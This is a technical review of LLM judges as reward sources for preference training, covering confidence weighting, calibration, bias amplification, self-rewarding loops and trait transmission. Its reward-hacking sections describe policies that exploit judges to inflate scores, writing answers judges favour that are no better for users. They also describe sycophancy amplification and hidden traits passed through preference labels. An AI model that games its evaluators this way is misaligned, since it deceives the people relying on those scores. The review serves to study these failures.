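The judge's overall accuracy allows a rough check of its calibration. A calibrated judge that agrees with people on 64.8% of pairs must have weights that average 0.30, so a much higher average would show overconfidence. The training loss encourages accurate probabilities on the training data, but a network that already orders most of those pairs correctly can lower its loss further by widening the margins, which may then be too wide on new pairs.

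Afzali and colleagues show a few cases where the judge and the human label disagree. In one, both replies just read "You're welcome", and the weight was 0.03. The small weight is sensible because the human label probably contains no information. In another, the user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and each reply explains where to download something. The weight was 0.9999, which implies odds of about 20,000 to 1 that the judge was right. Afzali and colleagues argue that confident disagreements like this deserve a large weight because the answers are clearly distinguishable, but neither reply is obviously better, and the human annotator preferred the one the judge rejected.

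*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured the link between confidence and accuracy directly by testing open models on pairs with human labels. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9 in 91% of cases, and 25% of those verdicts were wrong. CW-PO would give each of these high-confidence verdicts a weight of 0.8 or more, but their 75% accuracy supports an average weight of only 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B was less overconfident, but 18% of its verdicts at or above the same threshold were still wrong.

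Preference training may be one cause of this overconfidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that reinforcement learning and DPO push a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, because they reward a preferred output without matching its probability to how often it is correct. Supervised fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-4B's average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. They studied models' confidence in their own answers, so the result may not fully apply to comparisons, but most generative judges are chat models that have had preference training.

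Confidence can still be informative. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's confidence with human agreement at four levels of difficulty. The last two columns show CW-PO's formula applied to their figures.

| Judge's confidence | Human agreement | Weight from confidence | Weight from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
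| 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The judge's agreement with the human labels rose with its confidence, so it put the pairs in the right order. But its confidence was too low on the harder pairs. As a result, the formula would give the easiest group 3.5 times the weight of the hardest, while the human labels support a ratio of 1.8.

A developer with some human labels can correct such errors by temperature scaling, which divides every margin by the same number. Suppose verdicts with a margin of 2 are right 70% of the time instead of 88%. Dividing by 2.4 lowers the margin to 0.85 and the weight from 0.76 to 0.40. The method doesn't guarantee that margins will match accuracy exactly, since Abas and colleagues had already fitted a temperature to their judge, using 200 human-labelled examples from each domain.

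### When a bias raises the confidence

Temperature scaling cannot remove a bias, because it shrinks justified and unjustified margins alike. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to an answer's score for every extra 100 words. If two answers are equally good and one is 40 words longer, the margin is 0.2 and the weight is 0.10. If the difference is 400 words, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.76, so the pair with more padding has nearly eight times the effect on the policy.

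This follows from the formula, not from an experiment. To illustrate what it could do to a whole dataset, suppose the true differences in quality and the length bonuses both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and are unrelated. An unbiased judge would then choose the longer answer half the time.

| Use of the verdicts | Weight on correct verdicts | Weight on verdicts for the longer answer |
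|---|---|---|
| All equal | 85% | 65% |
| CW-PO weights | 94% | 71% |
| Top 30% only | over 99% | 78% |

Weighting verdicts by confidence makes the labels both more accurate and more biased. Large margins mostly come from pairs that differ in quality, but a large margin is more likely when the better answer is also longer, because the judge favors length. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the confident verdicts would see an improvement and miss the stronger bias toward longer answers.

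Afzali and colleagues do not report how length relates to their weights, but one of their examples suggests that CW-DPO may lead to longer summaries. For a post of about 60 words, the starting model's summary has 40 words and the CW-DPO model's has 62. They present the second as an example of better alignment. One example is not enough to establish a pattern, but they could easily publish the lengths of all the summaries.

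A developer could test directly whether the weight depends on length by comparing the weight with the difference in length on pairs that people rated as equally good. If the two are related, the developer could subtract a length term from the margin before calculating the weight, though this risks penalizing useful detail, as it does in length-controlled AlpacaEval.

Afzali and colleagues did test another systematic error by adding examples to the judge's training data that marked a harmful answer as preferred. When the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the CW-DPO policy's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. The score for Tao and Li's method fell further, from 70.1% to 62.2%. The bad labels still harmed CW-PO, but less than they harmed Tao and Li's method, and CW-PO's different judge may explain part of the difference.

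### Reading confidence from the judge's internal state

A developer can either prompt a generative judge to output its confidence or run it several times and count the votes. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) instead estimated confidence from the network's internal activity. Without changing the judge, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that uses the list of numbers representing the last token of the judge's output to predict whether the verdict was correct.

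Training minimises the probe's Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose verdicts of a certain kind are right 60% of the time. Predicting 0.9 gives an average score of 0.33, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.24. The probe therefore does best when it predicts the true rate.

The table shows the calibration error for Llama 70B as a judge. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping verdicts by confidence. PPE, whose two parts cover correctness and human preference, also supplied the probe's training data.

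| Test | Stated confidence | Ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe runs the judge only once, so it takes about a tenth of the compute of ten votes. It also worked on JudgeBench, which was not in its training data. On RewardBench it did worse than the simpler methods for this judge and most of the others. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are usually right on RewardBench, so a judge that always reports nearly full confidence looks well calibrated there, while the probe's more cautious estimates turn out too low.

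Radharapu and colleagues suggest using calibrated confidence to give uncertain judgements less weight in training. A probe's output could replace $\sigma(m)$ in CW-PO's formula, but the developer would need access to the judge's internal activity and several thousand labelled comparisons. The labels also reflect any bias of the people who made them. If annotators favour long answers, a probe trained on their choices will predict a high chance that the judge is correct when it prefers the longer answer.

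### Accepting only some verdicts

Badshah and colleagues use confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. Their method, SCOPE, runs the judge with the answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities it gives each answer. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the average is 0.55. CW-PO's formula would give this average a weight of 0.10, compared with 0.80 for the first order alone.

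SCOPE then sets a threshold using pairs with human labels. The developer chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the error rate, and the program finds the loosest threshold that satisfies

$$\text{wrong} - \alpha \times \text{accepted} \le -1$$

With a limit of 10% and 100 accepted verdicts, at most nine may be wrong. The −1 on the right is a safety margin for the next, unseen pair. Badshah and colleagues prove that the expected error rate among accepted verdicts then stays within the limit if the new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones.

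In the SCOPE experiments, error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9% with a limit of 10%. SCOPE rejects some verdicts to stay within the limit. On MT-Bench, it accepted 25% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and 54% of Llama-3.1-70B's at the 10% limit, but only 2% and 7% at a 5% limit. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, it accepted 59% and 94% at the 10% limit.

The experiments also show that confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. When the judges stated their confidence, the calibration error was lower than SCOPE's in 7 of 12 tests. But on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the stated figures scored between 0.45 and 0.50, while SCOPE's averaged probabilities scored between 0.69 and 0.82. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but CW-PO would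 give every pair the same weight, making it no different from ordinary DPO.

The guarantee limits how many accepted verdicts are wrong, but those errors can still share a bias that affects training. If the 10% that are wrong all favour the longer answer, the policy can learn from that pattern. Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a preference for length, so the judge still appears confident.

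### Uncertainty about the reasoning

TUR-DPO bases its weights on the answers instead of the judge's verdict. A language model breaks each answer's reasoning into steps and records which steps support which, and it repeats this three times. The uncertainty $u$ rises when the three results differ, or when a checking model is unsure whether the steps are correct. Abas and colleagues average $u$ over the two answers and set the weight to

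$$w = \frac{1.2}{1 + u}$$

with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.05. An uncertainty of 0.2 gives full weight, and an uncertainty of 1 gives 0.6. The median weight in their experiments was about 0.7, so the adjustment is milder than CW-PO's.

The method also adds a reward for sound reasoning to the DPO loss. Abas and colleagues removed each part in turn. The figures are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on factual questions.

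| Version | GSM8K | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.7 | 41.8 |
| Weights only | 58.9 | 42.1 |
| Reward only | 60.3 | 43.4 |
| Weights and reward | 62.8 | 45.1 |

The weights alone added 0.2 points on GSM8K, or about three of 1,319 problems, while the weights and the reward together added 2.5 points. The small gain from weighting alone is much weaker support for it than the CW-PO experiments provide, but the two kinds of weight measure different things. TUR-DPO would reduce the weight of a pair if both answers had shaky reasoning, even if one answer were plainly better.

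Abas and colleagues also flipped 20% of the labels at random. TUR-DPO kept 89% of its original score, while ordinary DPO kept 81%. The researchers credit the uncertainty weights for this difference, but swapping the chosen and rejected answers doesn't change their average uncertainty, so a flipped pair keeps the same weight. The weights therefore cannot single out the wrong labels.

Abas and colleagues warn against calculating the weights from the policy's own probabilities during training, because answers the policy already favours would gain more influence, making it favour them even more. They recommend calculating the weights with a frozen or slowly updated model, and watching for a growing correlation between the weights and the policy's confidence. Self-Rationale Calibration also uses policy confidence, so it carries a similar risk.

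CW-PO avoids this loop because its judge stays fixed, but a fixed judge can become unreliable as the policy changes. Afzali and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-3B write new answers throughout training and having the small judge label and weight them. On HH-RLHF, the policy scored 55.1%, compared with 73.3% in their main experiment with stored answers and 85.3% when a separate reward model labelled the new ones. Tao and Li's unweighted method scored 56.3%. The new answers differed from those the judge was trained on, and weighting by its confidence did not make up for the loss of accuracy.

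## Training against a judge: what the policy learns from its errors

A judge with a mild bias can produce a policy with a strong one, because training moves the policy towards the answers that score highest instead of making it copy the rate at which the judge prefers a feature. A small bonus that recurs on every prompt can therefore end up determining which answer the policy gives to most prompts.

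### How a small bonus grows

The penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model is usually a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. With $\lambda$ as its strength ($\beta$ in DPO), the best policy is the one from which DPO was derived:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If the judge adds a bonus $b$ to the reward of every answer that contains a list, the bonus multiplies the odds of a list (the share of answers with one divided by the share without) by $e^{b/\lambda}$. The table assumes a bonus of 0.5, a reference model that uses lists in 20% of its answers, and no other difference in reward.

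| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with this bonus for lists picks the list in 62% of otherwise equal pairs. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the policy trained against this judge uses a list 97% of the time.

Much smaller biases matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same multiplier to its example of a preference that moves from 0.50 to 0.53, which gives a margin of 0.12. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds by 3.3 and raises a 20% share to 45%. If the developer trains in rounds and resets the reference model each time, as in Self-Rationale Calibration, the multiplier applies in every round. Three rounds would bring the share to 90% if the judge gives the same bonus throughout and each round reaches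 its optimum.

### When the formula holds

The calculation assumes that answers with and without the feature otherwise earn the same rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a version that drops this assumption. If $p$ is the feature's original share, its share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over answers with the feature, $m_0$ is the average over answers without it, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The feature spreads whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

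Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average. Suppose that answers without a list all score 0, while nine in ten answers with a list score −0.3 and the tenth scores 1. Answers with a list score worse on average. With $\lambda$ at 1, their share of all answers falls slightly, from 20% to 19%, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1, it rises above 99%. A developer who compares only average rewards could therefore be wrong about whether lists will become more or less common.

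The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference model nearly always or almost never shows the feature. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from this amplification. This is true when optimisation is weak, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 raises a feature from 0.1% of answers to 13%.

They apply the formula to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement but cannot create one, so they trace its source to the comparisons that trained the reward model. In their experiments, agreement often earned a higher reward than correction, and the difference in reward predicted whether the policy came to agree more or less. They propose reducing the reward for agreement by the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from increasing. In the example with lists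 and equal rewards, that penalty would be 0.5. The method requires a reliable way to detect the unwanted feature in each answer.

Real training also departs from the formula. Shapira and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO as an approximation that works when the network is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence, but developers often stop earlier. Because the same network answers every prompt, it also cannot adjust each prompt's probabilities independently, and a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others. The formula is therefore best used to indicate the direction and possible size of the change rather than to forecast it.

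This caveat doesn't apply to sampling several answers and keeping the best, since that involves no training. If 20% of answers contain a list and each of these outscores every answer without one, the best of five answers contains a list with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. A developer who uses the top-ranked of five candidates as the chosen answer therefore starts with a dataset that already exaggerates the bias.

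### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

A judge that reasons before it scores might be a safer source of reward if the judge's errors are the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended prompts, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

The experiment needed a standard cheap enough to apply thousands of times, so the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b served as the "gold-standard" judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. Its scores supplied about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Later, gpt-oss-120b also scored the finished policies.

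The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges learned in two stages. First they imitated the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is known as distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold-standard ones:

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the small judge's score and $s$ is the gold-standard score. An error of three points earns 0.89, and an invalid score earns −1. Liu and colleagues say this second stage mainly fixed formatting. The share of malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

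The small judges provided the scores for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors, half of which ran the reasoning judge.

Most policies trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually earned that judge's maximum score of 9. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell sharply. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. With larger training judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

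With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The small judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge did not predict these outcomes. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' final gold-standard scores |
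|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with scoring criteria | 89.7 | low |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.1 | low |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 86.0 | low |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | high |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | high |

The judge with the best agreement on stored answers was a non-reasoning one that also received criteria written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt. A developer choosing by agreement would have picked it, yet policies trained on its scores still exploited it. Agreement on stored answers can miss this weakness because those answers come from ordinary models, while training pushes a policy toward the answers the judge scores most generously.

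### What a high score was worth

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They found that the policy had learned to write answers that judges prefer but that are no better for the user, and that it did so consistently. The gold-standard judge gave these answers high marks, even after repeated changes to its instructions.

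The answers also won on Arena-Hard-V2, which uses a different judge and format. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The table shows scores after a statistical correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
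| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter model matched o3, a much stronger reasoning model from 2025. Without the style correction, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2 and 97.2, so the correction removed only part of the inflation. The two Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark, perhaps because they started from different models.

The earlier comparison favors reasoning judges only if gpt-oss-120b's score measures quality, and the inspection showed that it did not for the Llama policy. A plausible explanation is that each policy exploits the errors of the judge that trains it. A non-reasoning judge has errors of its own, which gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, can detect. But a judge that learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may share its errors, so a policy that exploits them also raises its gold-standard score.

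The distillation experiment fits this explanation. Without distillation, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement dropped by less than one point, yet policies trained against it no longer did well under the gold-standard judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold-standard reasoning is essential. The reasoning may give the smaller judge better criteria, the gold-standard judge's blind spots, or both. Having people score the policies' answers would separate these possibilities, but the study has no human evaluation beyond the researchers' own reading.

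Longer reasoning also helped by the gold-standard measure. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning of three lengths:

| Reasoning effort | Average length in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge showed the most reward hacking. Those trained with the medium-effort judge scored better, but on average still lower than those trained with the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with roughly 165,000 for the others, which may partly explain its weakness. An unmodified Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without this training, brought only limited improvement.

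Comparing answers in pairs did not prevent the problem. Liu and colleagues trained pairwise judges that agreed with the gold-standard verdict on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The outcome was the same as with scores, and training took about six times as long because each group of eight answers forms 28 pairs.

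They also tried a KL penalty, with strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, on the Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. None of the strengths prevented reward hacking. By the amplification formula, all of them were weak, which may be why they failed. GRPO rescales rewards so that one standard deviation within a group counts as 1. Even at a strength of 0.1, an answer one standard deviation above another has its relative odds multiplied by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. This is only a rough guide because the rescaling changes as the policy does. A much stronger penalty might have prevented reward hacking while also holding back real improvement.

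Arena-Hard-V2 was not a fully independent check either, because OpenAI developed both its judge, GPT-4.1, and gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over the benchmark's other standard judge, Gemini 2.5, because GPT-4.1's results are more reproducible. Having Gemini 2.5 judge the same answers would show whether the weakness extends beyond OpenAI's models.

### Traits that pass through labels

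Reward hacking is sometimes visible in the answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can pass on a trait through answers that show no visible trace of it.

Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, with no particular bias. It received short lists of numbers and continued them, writing five continuations for each. The judge was a second copy of the same model, with an instruction that it loves a certain animal: cats, lions or pandas. A program calculated each continuation's log-probability under this instruction and under a neutral one:

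$$\Delta s = \log P(\text{numbers} \mid \text{loves cats}) - \log P(\text{numbers} \mid \text{neutral})$$

The continuation with the highest difference became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The program then trained the policy on these pairs. Afterwards, Magistrali and colleagues asked the policy for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions.

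Training on numbers might shift a model's preferences among animals for unrelated reasons, so the experiment included two controls. One policy was trained on labels made with the neutral instruction alone, and another on the original pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels transmit the preference for an animal, the policy trained on the original labels should shift towards that animal, and the policy trained on the swapped labels should shift away from it.

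The table shows how much the normal and swapped policies differ in their preference for the target animal, apparently in percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning used only one answer from each pair, while DPO used both.

| Animal | Supervised, round 1 | Supervised, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
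| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

For cats, the normal DPO policy was 5.47 above the neutral control and the swapped policy was 7.87 below it. For lions, the figures were 9.51 above and 3.73 below. For both animals, the policies moved in the predicted directions, which is good evidence that the labels carried the liking. The panda result under DPO is too small to add much evidence.

DPO transmitted far more than supervised fine-tuning for two of the three animals. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, which may isolate the faint pattern that the judge selected. But it also used 30,000 training examples, while supervised fine-tuning used 10,000, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

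In the second round, each policy wrote new continuations, the judge labelled them, and training continued. The effect grew for all three animals under supervised fine-tuning and shrank for all three under DPO. The paper's abstract reports that traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but its results support this only for supervised fine-tuning.

The judge picks a chosen and a rejected answer from five continuations. There are 20 ways to do this, so each example can carry up to 4.3 bits. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per example, but that counts only the label, not the choice of which two continuations enter the dataset.

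The main experiment also differs from ordinary judging. The program selects the numbers that a cat-loving copy of the policy would be most likely to write, without ever prompting the judge to say which answer is better. In *Preference Leakage*, the judges gave ordinary verdicts on written answers.

An appendix reports a test of a more common setup, in which the judge sees each pair of continuations in both orders and picks the one that better fits its preferences. Training used DPO. The table shows how often the normal policy favoured the target animal more strongly than the swapped policy did. If the labels carried no signal, the figure should be around 50%.

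| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to love the animal | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned to love it, and instructed | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned to love it, no instruction | 0% | 58% | 70% |

The 0% in the first row means that the swapped policy favoured cats more on all 50 questions, not that there was no effect. The questions are rewordings of one another, so a tiny difference between two policies can shift the answers to all of them in the same direction. Magistrali and colleagues read the row as a sign that ordinary verdicts resist this kind of transfer, but the safest reading is that these results are too unstable to show whether ordinary verdicts transmit a trait.

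The experiment therefore shows that preference labels can carry a hidden trait when the judge's probabilities select the pairs and the judge shares the policy's architecture. Earlier work on hidden traits in training data, which Magistrali and colleagues follow, found stronger effects between models of the same architecture. Filtering the answers would not help a developer prevent this, because a neutral model wrote them and they contain only numbers. A developer who also labelled some of the pairs with an unrelated judge and compared the two sets of labels might find a systematic difference.

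### When the policy judges itself

The judge and the policy are most alike when they are the same model, as in the training method that Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a fixed reward model limits what the policy can learn, and that a model that judges its own answers could improve at both answering and judging.

The starting model was Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of evaluation. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one out of 5. It scored every answer three times, and the scores were averaged to reduce random variation. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

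On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. These figures are not corrected for length. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated the first-round model better than its predecessor on 55.5% of prompts, worse on 11.7%, and tied on the rest. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues inferred that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and expected the gains to level off.

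*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses such loops theoretically, using the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer as the answer's reward. With this reward in the amplification formula, $\lambda$ at 1 and the current model as the reference, each round squares the odds between two answers. If a model gives one answer with probability 60% and another with 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This makes the model more reliable if the more common answer is right and confidently wrong if it is not, but in either case the model learns nothing from outside. The gains must also fade, since after a few rounds there is little probability left to move.

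### CREAM's consistency check

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) looked for a way to detect unreliable self-generated labels without outside help. It used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size judge poorly when prompted for scores, so the reward was the DPO score, which is the log-probability of an answer under the current model minus its log-probability under the initial one.

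CREAM has the model write five answers to each prompt, then ranks them with the current model and again with the model from the previous round. If two answers are about equally good, the rankings will often disagree about their order. CREAM measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on eight, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

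The program averages tau over all prompts and converts it to a consistency rate between 0 and 1:

$$C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}, \qquad L = C \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{chosen, rejected}) + (1 - C) \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{rejected, chosen})$$

The second term is the loss with the labels reversed, so the combined loss is equivalent to training on soft labels like those in Constitutional AI. A tau of 0.6 gives a label of 0.8, or a target margin of 1.39. Every pair in a round gets the same label, so CREAM softens the labels for all pairs when the two models often disagree, rather than only for the pairs they disagree about.

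The table shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. Before the loop began, Llama-3 scored 80.24 and Llama-2 scored 49.35.

| Source of labels | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| The model itself, fixed softening | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| The model itself, CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
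| An outside reward model | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Without any check, the loop barely helped Llama-3 and lowered Llama-2's score by more than nine points in two rounds. Softening the labels by a fixed amount prevented that drop, and Llama-2 finished slightly above its starting score. Calculating that amount from the rankings instead added only 0.56 points for Llama-2 but 2.08 for Llama-3, and the developer doesn't have to search for the best fixed value.

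The outside reward model raised Llama-2's score by ten points, while CREAM raised it by about one. The comparison favours the outside model, because Wang and colleagues also gave it the correct answers to the training questions. Even so, the result suggests that a weak model training on its own judgments lacks information, and that checking those judgments for consistency cannot add any.

Consistency between rounds, like consistency between answer orders, doesn't rule out bias. A model that prefers longer answers in both rounds can score highly. CREAM's consistency reached 0.92 in the second round, compared with 0.46 for the unchecked loop, but gentler training may have contributed to this by leaving successive models more alike, so that they would agree more often even if both were wrong. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy, and found that CREAM's rankings matched the correct labels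 more often than the unchecked model's, though never on more than about 70% of pairs.

### Why later rounds add less

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the self-rewarding method with Llama-3-8B for four rounds. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.92% to 26.93%, 30.38%, 34.87% and finally 35.49%. Gains were about four points in each of the first three rounds but only 0.6 in the fourth. Average answer length hardly changed, so longer answers do not explain the earlier gains.

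*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) attributes the slowdown to chosen and rejected answers becoming too similar. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too, so the pairs provide little training signal. A judge's biases also have the most influence on close pairs, so the later rounds may contain a larger share of biased labels.

The paper's remedy takes the two answers in a pair from different stages of training, which keeps them more distinct. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate reached 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 instead of 21.5. Models judged the answers in both benchmarks, so some of these gains could come from learning to write what judges score highly. The method was also 2.66 points more accurate than the best self-rewarding model on TruthfulQA, which has known answers.

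*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole. A single step is easier to check than a complete proof, but the model that made a mistake in a step may still fail to detect it.

Using an outside judge instead of the model itself does not guarantee steady progress either. In the CREAM experiments, Llama-3 trained with an outside reward model scored 83.09 after the first round but 82.12 after the second. Most of that decline came from school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 80.82% to 76.04%, below the 78.39% it had scored before the loop began.
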